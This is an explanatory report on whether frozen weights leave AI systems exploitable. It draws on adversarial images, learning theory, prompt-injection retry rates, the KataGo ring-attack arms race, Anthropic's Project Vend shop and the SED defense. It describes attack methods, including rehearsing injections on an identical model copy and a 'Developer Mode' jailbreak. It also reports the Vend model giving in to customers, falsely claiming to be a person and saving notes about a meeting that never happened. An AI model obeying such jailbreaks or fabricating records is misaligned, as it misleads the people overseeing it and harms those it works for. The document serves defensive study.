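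Research on altered images shows why it is difficult to compare AI models and people fairly. An attacker can make an image-recognition model mislabel a picture by slightly changing its pixels, even though the picture looks almost the same to a person. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such changes affect people as well. The researchers designed changes that fooled several models at once, then showed people the pictures for a fraction of a second. The changes shifted people's answers toward the label the researchers had chosen. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found a small effect even when people could look for as long as they liked. When asked which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat,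 people chose the one altered toward "cat" slightly more often than chance, although neither picture showed a cat.

The effect on people is far weaker than the effect on models, but the researchers had optimized the changes against models. Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate how each pixel affects its answer, adjust the picture and repeat this thousands of times. Nobody can do this with a person, because we can't read these effects from a brain, and people get tired and remember earlier attempts. The experiments therefore show how well attacks on models carry over to people, but not how vulnerable people would be to an equally thorough search for their own weaknesses.

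### Why a gap would not show that frozen weights are to blame

All the comparisons between people and agents measure how susceptible each is at one moment. To test whether frozen weights matter, researchers would have to show the same people and agents the same trick repeatedly and see whether only the people improve. None of these studies did that. Tang and colleagues even varied the order of the tasks to reduce the effect of learning.

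People came to these tests with years of experience online. One of Guo and colleagues' participants closes pop-ups by instinct, and another is used to messages that try to shame users into agreeing. The agents had whatever they had learned about such designs in training. A person who stopped learning would still have the habit of closing pop-ups, so if agents do worse, the cause may be that their training covered too little of this, rather than that it has ended.

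## When does a fixed strategy lose to an opponent who learns?

A learning opponent can find a flaw in a fixed strategy and use it in every later round, but a strategy with no flaw loses nothing by being fixed. Game theorists have proved both claims for simple games. They have also proved that an opponent can exploit some learners through the way they learn, sometimes for large gains.

### Rock-paper-scissors

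Suppose two people play many rounds of rock-paper-scissors, scoring 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. This is a zero-sum game, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. One player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, and never changes these probabilities. A frozen model resembles this player because its outputs vary but the probabilities behind them don't.

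Against a player who chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 points a round. Always playing rock would gain nothing and always playing scissors would lose 0.1, so paper is the best response. The exploitability of a strategy is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against it, which here is 0.1 points a round, or 100 points over 1,000 rounds.

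Now suppose the player chooses each move at random, a third of the time. Wins and losses then balance on average whatever the opponent does, so the exploitability is zero. This is the minimax strategy, which minimizes the opponent's largest possible average gain. The player can use it forever, and even announce it in advance, without losing on average. But the player doesn't win on average either, even against someone who always plays rock.

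A third player learns, using a rule called Hedge or multiplicative weights. For each move, this player keeps a running total of the points it would have earned by playing that move in every round so far. It then picks a move at random, with probability proportional to the move's weight, e^(ηU), where U is the move's total and η is a learning rate. For a game of 1,000 rounds, a good learning rate is about 0.047, so each extra point raises a move's weight by about 5%. After 20 rounds against an opponent who always plays paper, the player chooses scissors 65% of the time, and it wins most rounds from then on.

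Hedge guarantees low regret. Regret is how much worse a learner did than the best single fixed action would have done in hindsight. If the opponent has played paper 400 times and rock and scissors 300 times each, always playing scissors would have earned 100 points, so a player who earned 60 has a regret of 40. *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (2024) gives the standard bound. With N actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, regret after T rounds is at most

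ln N / η + ηT / 8.

The first term is large if the player learns too slowly, and the second is large if the player overreacts to each result. The best choice of η gives a bound of √((T/2) ln N). Payoffs in rock-paper-scissors run from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide, so the bound doubles to √(2T ln 3). That is about 47 points over 1,000 rounds and 148 over 10,000.

In this game, a limit on regret is also a limit on losses. Whatever the opponent plays, one of the three replies wins, one ties and one loses, so the three running totals add up to zero and the best of them can't be negative. A Hedge player who finishes within 47 points of the best total therefore loses at most 47 points on average. The guarantee is weak in a short game. For roughly the first 220 rounds, the player who favors rock loses less than the limit on Hedge's losses. After that, the fixed player's losses exceed the limit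 by a growing amount, because they grow in proportion to T and the limit grows only with √T.

Keeping a flaw secret doesn't protect a fixed player for long, because an opponent can also use Hedge to attack. An opponent who plays Hedge without knowing about the other player's bias toward rock would still win at least 53 points on average over 1,000 rounds (the 100 that always playing paper would earn, minus at most 47 of regret), and at least 852 over 10,000.

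The even mixer is safer than the Hedge player, however. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that in rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows the learner's rule can win an amount that grows with √T against a family of learning rules that includes Hedge. One way is to repeat paper, rock, scissors. After paper, the Hedge player leans toward scissors, and the opponent plays rock. After rock, the player leans toward paper, and the opponent plays scissors. A person would soon spot the cycle, but the Hedge player looks only at the running totals, which return to zero every third round. With the learning rates that give the bounds above, the opponent wins about 16 points over 1,000 rounds and 50 over 10,000.

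A badly designed learner does far worse. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) discusses a rule that always picks the action that has earned the most so far. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows this rule can predict and beat every move. More generally, any learner that doesn't randomize has high regret against a suitable opponent.

| Player | Opponent | Average loss over 1,000 rounds | Average loss over 10,000 rounds |
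|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 40% rock | Always plays paper | 100 | 1,000 |
| Fixed, even mix | Anyone | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | Anyone | At most 47 | At most 148 |
| Hedge | Repeats paper, rock, scissors | About 16 | About 50 |
| Always plays the best move so far | Knows the rule | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |

A fixed strategy therefore hurts a player only when it has a flaw, which the player can never correct. The dark-pattern tests found many flaws in AI agents, so the models now on sale are closer to the player who favors rock than to the one who mixes all three moves evenly.

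### What retries add

An attacker in rock-paper-scissors wins one point at a time, but someone trying to get a password out of an AI agent needs to succeed only once. If each attempt works with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63%. If the target shuts the attacker out after ten attempts, the chance is about 1%.

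A defender needs a record of failed attempts to shut an attacker out, but it doesn't need to learn much. NIST, the US standards agency, requires login systems that follow its guidelines to limit the number of failed attempts. A login page with such a limit counts failures by a fixed rule and learns nothing about how the attacker is guessing. The count works only if the system can recognize a failed attempt and tell who made it. An attacker with 100 accounts and ten attempts on each is back to a 63% chance of success. Wrong passwords are easy to recognize, but a failed prompt injection may look like any other odd sentence on a web page.

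An attacker can get retries of this kind by starting fresh sessions. Unless saved notes or the developer's monitoring interfere, the same prompt is as likely to work on the thousandth attempt as on the first.

An attacker can also rehearse on an identical copy of a model, whereas a phone scammer has no duplicate of a particular victim to practice on. Someone who wants to hijack another person's agent can open an account with the same provider, test attacks there, and send the victim only the version that worked. The victim's agent receives only one attempt, so a limit on failures never takes effect. The copy can even be in a different product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as having identical weights but different safeguards, so a weakness in the weights could show up in both.

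In practice, attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The likely reason for the gap is that the chance of success varies a lot between situations, so an attacker gets through quickly where the model has a weakness and gains little from further attempts elsewhere.

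Results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, also fit this explanation. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, an attack on the model in a restricted coding environment failed 200 times out of 200. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, with extended thinking switched on, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards lowered the final figure to 57.1%. The weights were the same in both settings, and retries paid off only in the one where the model was already weak. (Newer models are harder to attack. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection.)

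Even so, 200 failures in a row don't prove that there is no flaw. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts has an 82% chance of failing 200 times in a row. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before releasing it to answer billions a day. They propose measuring how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, even if it produced none, and extrapolating from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

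Those forecasts assume that later queries resemble the test queries, but an attacker will try to make them different. After 6,000 attempts to attack an AI assistant failed, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) warned that this was no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would be strong evidence that the same attackers would succeed less than once in 1,000 tries, but much weaker evidence that an attack none of them thought of would fail.

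### How an opponent can exploit a learner

The Hedge player lost little to the three-move cycle, but learners can lose much more in games that are not zero-sum. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer who is learning how to bid. Its main example, converted here into dollars and 1,200 rounds, works as follows.

The item is worth $1 to the buyer in half of the rounds, $2 in a quarter and $4 in a quarter, at random. The buyer knows the value before bidding but finds out the price only afterwards. A seller who charges the same price throughout can expect $1,200 at most, because a price of $1 sells every item, $2 sells half of them and $4 sells a quarter.

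But the seller can do better by luring the buyer. In each round, the buyer can bid $4 or stay out. A bid of $4 wins the item for free in the first 600 rounds, but the buyer has to pay the $4 in the last 600. The buyer keeps a separate running total for each of the three values and goes on bidding at a value as long as past bids at that value have made money overall. Braverman and colleagues call such learners "mean-based", meaning they rarely choose an action whose total is well behind the best total. Hedge and many other standard learning rules are mean-based.

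| Value of the item | Buyer's gain in the free rounds | After the price rises to $4 |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $600 | Breaks even on each purchase and keeps buying |
| $2 | $300 | Loses $2 on each purchase, and the total reaches zero only at the end |
| $1 | $300 | Loses $3 on each purchase and stops at about round 800 |

The seller sells every item from round 601 to round 800 and about half after that, for a total of $1,600, a third more than the best constant price brings in. The seller can collect almost the full $2,400 that the items are worth to the buyer by offering the buyer a larger set of bids and timing the free and expensive periods for each one.

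The buyer's regret stays low throughout. At a value of $2, for instance, the buyer ends with nothing, but would also have earned nothing by never bidding. Regret compares the buyer's choices with a single fixed action at the prices the seller actually charged, so it doesn't account for the seller choosing those prices to fit the buyer's habits.

A buyer who didn't learn might have done better. If the seller posted prices in advance, a buyer with a fixed rule of never paying more than the item is worth would keep all $1,200 of value from the free rounds, while the learner ends up with $600. Braverman and colleagues argue in the learner's defense that it can't know whether the high prices will last. A buyer who gave up after one bad round would be easy to exploit in other ways.

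A better learning rule solves the problem. When the item is worth $2, the buyer would have done better to stop at round 800, as it did when the value was $1. Braverman and colleagues constructed a rule that also keeps this kind of regret low, and proved that no seller can earn appreciably more against it than the best constant price would bring in.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extended the analysis to games in general. They compared an opponent's winnings with what the opponent could get by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the learner respond as well as possible. In one of their games, the best announced strategy earns nothing, but an opponent who plays one move for the first half and another for the second half averages about 1 point a round against a mean-based learner.

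They also proved that such a lasting advantage is impossible in zero-sum games, against a learner with only two actions, or against a learner with low swap regret. Swap regret measures how much better the learner would have done by replacing one action with another wherever it appeared, for example by playing paper every time it played rock. Hartline explains that a learner with low swap regret judges each action by the rounds in which it chose that action, so an opponent can't use old results to keep it from switching. Computer scientists know how to convert any low-regret learner into one with low swap regret, although the protection can take a very long time to take effect.

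A shopping agent and a shop can both gain from a fair sale, so their dealings are not zero-sum, and the larger kind of exploitation is possible in principle. All of these attacks assume an opponent who knows how the learner updates. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, outside zero-sum games, no efficient method can always find an attack close to the best one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. But an attacker doesn't need the best plan and can try a simple one, such as giving something away before overcharging for it.

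### What does not carry over to language models

The guarantees for both fixed and learning players depend on a short, known list of moves. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone can check that an even mix has no flaw. An attacker can send a language model any text the model can read, so nobody can check that a frozen model has no flaw. Go is somewhere in between, since its rules are exact but it has far too many positions to check. Hedge's guarantee also weakens as the number of possible actions grows. If the actions are all 100-token replies drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, then ln N is about 1,150 and the bound for 1,000 rounds is about 1,500 points. That bound is useless because nobody can lose more than 1,000 points in 1,000 rounds.

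Unlike Hedge, real learners can generalize from one text to similar ones, but they would still need to know how well they had done. In the model Hartline starts from, a learner sees after every round what each possible action would have earned. Other learning rules need only the payoff of the action taken, but even that is often unclear for a chatbot. The same question about toxic gases may come from a student or a poisoner, and the chatbot may not find out whether its answer was useful or disastrous.

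Unnoticed harm is worse for a learner than missing information, because the learner can draw the wrong lesson from it. Suppose a bill-paying agent gets credit for every bill it clears and never finds out which ones were fake. Hedge would then make it more and more willing to pay. The fake bills would affect the agent as the free rounds affected the buyer, except that the agent's running total would never fall. A frozen agent would at least stay as careful as it was on its first day.

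The theorems also assume that no single round matters very much. Hedge's guarantee allows 47 more losses than wins over 1,000 rounds. That is tolerable if each loss is the size of a parking fine, but losing the deposit on a house even once may leave the victim with nothing to protect in later rounds. Hartline's basic model excludes this possibility by assuming that an action affects only the payoff in its own round. When a single loss can be this large, neither a person nor a model can rely on learning from the first attack, so the first attack has to fail. Willison advises against deploying any system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

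## What happened when players found flaws in game AIs that could not learn?

Once players found a flaw in a frozen game AI, they could use it in game after game until the developer changed the weights. In the most closely studied case, retraining blocked each known attack, but a variation on it soon worked.

Two early examples come from OpenAI's bots for the battle game Dota 2. In August 2017, the company showed a bot that beat top professionals one on one. When other players got a turn, some soon found odd ways to win. One was to get the bot's computer-controlled soldiers to chase the player around the map, which left the bot's tower without cover. In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play the bot's five-player successor, OpenAI Five, for a few days. It won more than 99% of its games, but a few teams found ways to beat it repeatedly.

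During a live game in January 2019, the professional StarCraft II player MaNa found a weakness in AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind that had won all five of their earlier games. He kept flying a few units to the edge of its base and pulling them out when its army came back to defend. The army turned around every time, and he used the delay to build the force that won. This was a single game against a version of AlphaStar that he hadn't played before, so it is only an anecdote. There is much better evidence from the board game Go.

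### A blind spot in KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, created by David Wu, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then looks ahead from the most promising moves. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. The 2022 network probably played better than any human when it used about 128 or more visits per move.

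KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. An attacker starts a small group that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the attacker then slowly surrounds from outside. Someone who has played for a few months could probably find the moves that save the ring. KataGo typically keeps estimating its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before it loses the whole ring.

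Wu suggested an explanation in an online discussion. The network seems to count a group's empty neighboring points by passing information from each stone to the next. If the stones form a ring, the information can travel around it, and the network may count the same points two or three times. When Wu edited positions just enough to break the ring, the misjudgment went away. He estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better way of counting. He was more than 70% confident in this general explanation.

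### The search that found it

People had used KataGo heavily since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting this flaw. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, and that program found the flaw. It could submit any position to the copy's network and see the output, but could not read the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves. Whenever it was winning often enough, the researchers gave it a harder opponent, either a later version of KataGo or one that searched more.

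The attacking program first learned to lure KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This trick worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and learning it took 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. The researchers then gave KataGo a fixed rule against passing early, and the trick failed in all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the training against the patched version, the attacking program learned to exploit rings instead, which took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training.

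The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, even without the rule about passing. More search helped KataGo, but slowly. The attack still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, where a single move can take over an hour on a powerful home computer. These win rates are a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost and gave it a billion visits to find a saving move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

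### People who learned the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacking program's games and then used the ring attack himself, without computer help during play. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes his 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the Go server KGS, which ran a customized KataGo. The bot made the same mistake in all 15 games, letting him capture the ring each time. He won 14 and lost the other because the bot had enough points elsewhere.

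Pelrine also beat this bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a top professional beat practically anyone. Much weaker players could use the flaw too. *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread on a Go forum, mentions a successful attack by a player ranked 5 kyu, a middling amateur. The flaw wasn't limited to one set of weights, since others used the attack against several rival programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

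The attacking program is bad at Go. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a Go novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. In a month on the Go server KGS, it played over 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, close to a beginner's.

Wang's games are weak evidence that novices lack the kind of flaw KataGo has. The program he beat had trained against KataGo and never against him, and it chose its moves on the assumption that he would reply as KataGo would. The team predicts that it would have lost even with an accurate model of him, because it does poorly against some other versions of KataGo. As with the altered images that researchers designed against models, the games show only how well the attack works on a person it wasn't designed for, and not how Wang would do against a program trained to beat him.

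### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-picked positions in which a ring attack was under way, and he later added more positions. By May 2023, KataGo won 94.1% of its games against the original attack even without search, according to *Early adversarial training*, another page on the project's site. But the researchers then trained the attacking program further against the repaired network, and the program won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000. It still captured a ring, but built it at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

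*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by members of the same team, tested three defenses. The first was Wu's, which had been running for a year by December 2023. The original attack no longer worked, but a retrained one won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The researchers also found the "gift attack", which exploited a different flaw. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier board position. This brought one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but rarely worked against deeper search.

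Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. According to the paper's longer version, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the retrained ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% against KataGo's May 2024 network, and the gift attack's fell from 91% to zero. The researchers then trained another attack, which made KataGo build a bigger ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

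The second defense was an arms race in which the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attack, trained the attack against the new KataGo, and repeated this nine times. With a moderate amount of search, each new KataGo beat the earlier attacks in nearly every game. But the ninth attack still won 59% of games against the ninth KataGo at 4,096 visits. Two attacks that the researchers trained separately, without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only about 5% at 4,096. The arms race therefore gave some protection against new attacks, at least when KataGo searched deeply.

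The third defense changed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each point on the board exchanges information only with nearby points at each step. Wu's explanation suggested that this design might cause the flaw, though he said he didn't know whether another would do better. The researchers trained a new Go program from scratch with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original ring attack, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the attack won 78% at 65,536 visits, a setting at which the new program probably played better than any human.

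| Version attacked | Success of an older attack | Success of a new attack at 4,096 visits | Success of a new attack with deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before repairs | No older ring attack | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5.9% (no search) | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096 visits) | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |
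| KataGo after nine rounds | About 3% (300 visits) | 59% | 42% (65,536 visits) |
| Transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | Not reported | 78% (65,536 visits) |

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat, since no later attack on it reached 97% at 4,096 visits. But the computation needed to train an attack didn't rise steadily. Retraining the attack for the network of December 2023 took 1,098 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), while the bigger-ring attack of 2024 took 293. The researchers think the earlier run was inefficient, so the drop doesn't show that the newer network was easier to attack.

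People could also copy some of the new attacks. *Positional adversarial training* reports that Pelrine needed more than 20 tries to make the retrained ring attack work at 512 visits, but the bigger-ring attack worked on his third try at 4,096 visits. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo didn't search. The transformer was the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits.

### Since 2024

In May 2024, KataGo's developers began releasing larger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. A major release in 2026 added support for transformers, which now play much better than the older design for the same computing power. Judging by the earlier transformer's results, the new design alone probably won't remove the flaw, but that transformer's training run was much smaller and included none of Wu's ring positions.

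Also in 2026, Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's best players, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. He apparently won through ordinary good play, without the ring attack. Pelrine, a far weaker player, had once given a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and still won.

### Was freezing to blame?

The flaw developed during training, before the weights were frozen. Wu and a network of volunteers had trained KataGo for years through self-play without removing it. When a program misjudges rings, an opponent that misjudges them in the same way rarely exploits the mistake. The transformer became vulnerable early in its training, and grew more vulnerable as it got better at Go.

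The retrained ring attack of 2023 is an even clearer test, because its target kept learning. The researchers trained the attack against 17 successive versions of KataGo released between August and December. It kept working as KataGo changed, and it also worked against later versions until Wu added positions from the attack to the training data. A small number of relevant examples soon stopped an attack that had survived months of ordinary practice, so the main problem was poor coverage in training.

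Improving at Go can even remove a protection against attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* points out that some beginners waste moves capturing stones that their opponent couldn't save anyway, which can take away stones that an attacker needs. They stop once they learn that these captures are unnecessary. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in an early version of KataGo, which often escaped one form of the attack because it made so many needless defensive moves.

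Freezing the weights made the flaw much more useful to attackers. It let the attacking program practice for thousands of GPU-days against an opponent that stayed the same or changed slowly, and let Pelrine win repeatedly with the same plan. A version that updated after every game might have stopped him sooner. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that change while an attacker is still learning, but did not test any.

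The repairs generalized badly. To a person, the ring attacks are all variations on one idea, and someone who knew how to stop one would almost certainly know how to stop the rest. KataGo had to learn to stop many of them separately. Over the nine-round arms race, training the defense took 282 GPU-days, while finding the attacks took 5,114. The researchers gave the attacker the last turn, and a tenth round of training would probably have blocked the ninth attack too. But a developer who waits for attackers to reveal each variation can block it only afterward, and one who wants to block it sooner has to spend the compute to find it.

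Defending a Go program should be easy, because an attacker can only place a stone or pass. But Go programs may be unusually fragile, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A friend can tell a novice to watch out for rings, and a language model can at least read such a warning, but KataGo takes only board positions and game settings as input, so Wu had to teach it with examples.

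## Can a model resist better by learning from its context or its notes?

A model can resist better by learning from its context or its notes, up to a point. It can use a written warning as soon as it reads it, and in one set of tests, saved rules about past attacks cut the success of new attacks by roughly half or more. But these rules can also make a model refuse legitimate requests, and anyone who can influence what a model saves can affect its behavior long afterward.

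### Learning within a conversation

Developers can put warnings or examples of attacks into a model's context, and the model can reason about what it reads before it acts. General warnings are a blunt tool. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Membrane*, tested a standing reminder to respond responsibly on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, against six automated jailbreak methods. The reminder cut the attack success rate of four of them from around 90% to between 36% and 53%. The other two, which disguise the wording of a request, still worked about 80% of the time. The model also refused 16% to 20% of harmless requests, up from less than 2%, so part of the protection came from refusing more of everything. (Specific warnings had limits too in the dark-pattern tests, where they only partly protected agents.)

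A bigger problem is that the attacker writes some of the text the model learns from. In a jailbreak, that may be half the conversation. In a prompt injection, it is only a web page or an email, but the attacker can make it look like a message from the user. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, point out that a model reads instructions and data as one continuous text and can't reliably tell which source a passage came from. A model can therefore learn both true and false claims from its context. The agent that reasoned its way into buying the advertised air fryer was learning from the wrong part of its context.

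And any caution the model does learn disappears as soon as the attacker opens a new conversation.

### A shop that kept giving discounts

Saved notes can carry a lesson into the next session if the agent writes it down, finds it again and acts on it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* shows how this can go wrong. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It had a tool for saving notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context.

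The customers were Anthropic employees, and they immediately tried to get the model to misbehave. They talked it into issuing many discount codes, and other customers then used those codes to bargain down their own prices. The model also gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. The model agreed that this was a problem and, after more discussion, announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

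Anthropic doesn't say whether the shopkeeper had put this decision in its notes, so it may have lost the lesson or had the lesson in front of it and ignored it. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it far too ready to agree to requests. If so, a note against discounts would have had to overcome a tendency in the weights every time a customer asked for one. (The model's training also helped it at times. It turned down orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.)

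The notes were also sometimes false. At one point the model claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place.

The shop did much better in its second phase, and money-losing weeks became rare, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025). Anthropic had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, but it had also changed the tools, instructions and procedures. It did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the models.

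Some of the new tools prevented mistakes whether or not the model had learned anything. The inventory system always showed what the shop had paid for each item, and payment links let the shopkeeper collect money before placing an order. Anthropic counts procedures among the most effective changes. When customers requested a new product, the model had previously just named a low price, but new instructions made it research prices and delivery times before answering. Better instructions also reduced unwise discounts.

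Adding a second AI agent as chief executive was less successful. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop more than discounts did. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model, so the chief executive had many of the same weaknesses as the shopkeeper it was supposed to correct.

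The people behind the shop, then, did most of the learning. They saw what had gone wrong and changed its tools and instructions to address it, which is central repair on a small scale. Customers pressed for discounts less often, but Anthropic says this was largely because they had moved on to other tricks. One employee got both agents to agree to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, a type of contract US law has banned since 1958. Another convinced the shopkeeper that staff had elected a colleague named Mihir as chief executive.

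### Turning failures into rules

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, automated much of what Anthropic's staff did by hand. Their system, SED, keeps a library of written rules and adds to it when an attack succeeds. The agent's weights never change. SED works like this:

1. When a request arrives, SED finds up to three rules whose text is most similar to it. It adds them to the agent's instructions, along with any broader rules that cover them.
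2. The agent carries out the task or refuses.
3. A judge reads the full record of what the agent did and decides whether it was harmful. The judge is the same model as the agent, called separately. If it finds no harm, SED saves nothing.
4. If the judge does find harm, it describes what went wrong. SED saves the record and writes up to three new rules, each of which states when it applies, what signs to look for and how to respond.
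5. SED compares each new rule with similar ones already in the library. It merges duplicates and groups related rules under a broader one, which may catch variants that the specific rules miss.

One rule came from a case where the agent wrote disinformation about election fraud after a user told it to enter a fictional "Developer Mode" with no restrictions. Under the rule, the agent should refuse such role-play but help with any harmless task inside it. SED used this rule 303 times and recorded 289 of those uses as successes.

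Le and colleagues tested SED on three open-weight models against two adaptive attackers, programs that use the agent's responses to revise their next attempt. The attackers had a limited number of tries to get the agent to fulfill each harmful request, drawn from the standard HarmBench collection.

| Model | Attacker | Success with no defense | With the best of four other defenses | With SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
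| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

SED helped most on DeepSeek V4 Flash, by far the easiest of the three models to attack. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had less room to improve, and their gains ranged from 7 to 23 percentage points. On Kimi K3, SED beat the next-best defense by only two or three points.

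Much of the benefit came from just showing the model past attacks. When the researchers put records of successful attacks into DeepSeek V4 Flash's context, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell from 98% to 42%. Turning the records into rules lowered it to 28%, and organizing the rules lowered it to 18%. In-context learning can be a strong defense if someone chooses the right text for the model to learn from.

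The rules also kept working after SED stopped learning. In a test on GLM-5.2, X-Teaming succeeded on 23.4% of requests with no defense. Its success rate fell to 13.4% when the researchers let SED learn from the first 100 requests and then froze its library, and to 9.4% when SED kept learning throughout. So SED achieved about 10 points of the 14-point reduction with a library that was frozen for most of the test.

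SED learns only from attacks that work, so some have to work first. In a run of 100 requests on DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on ten, including the earliest requests, when the library was still empty. A developer could prevent some of these early successes by supplying rules in advance, which SED allows.

### What the rules cost

SED takes fairly little compute. On 286 coding tasks, agents with SED used fewer tokens than agents with no defense, because they refused harmful tasks early instead of finishing them. That comparison leaves out the judge, which reads the record of every completed task. Le and colleagues estimate that this adds roughly one reading per task.

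On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that take several steps, SED prevented less harm than two other defenses but interfered less with legitimate work. Agents with SED scored 6.2% for harm, compared with 3.0% for Llama Guard 3, an ordinary safety classifier, and 1.6% for SafeHarbor, which looks up rules in a fixed library. On AgentHarm's harmless tasks, agents scored 67.3% with no defense, 63.1% with SED, 57.5% with Llama Guard 3 and 41.8% with SafeHarbor.

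Another defense, DRIFT, doesn't have this drawback and did better than SED on a coding test. Before each task, DRIFT lists permitted and forbidden actions, then checks the agent's actions against the list. In the test, agents' working code exposed sensitive information 1.5% of the time with DRIFT and 2.9% with SED, and agents completed almost as many tasks with DRIFT as with SED. An agent that can work out in advance what a task should involve doesn't always need to learn from attacks.

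SED also depends on the accuracy of its judge. Some harmless AgentHarm tasks include steps that look harmful on their own, such as paying an investigator through a dark-web service. The judge marked some of these tasks as harmful, and the rules SED wrote in response then blocked similar harmless tasks. Le and colleagues didn't test whether a better judge would avoid this.

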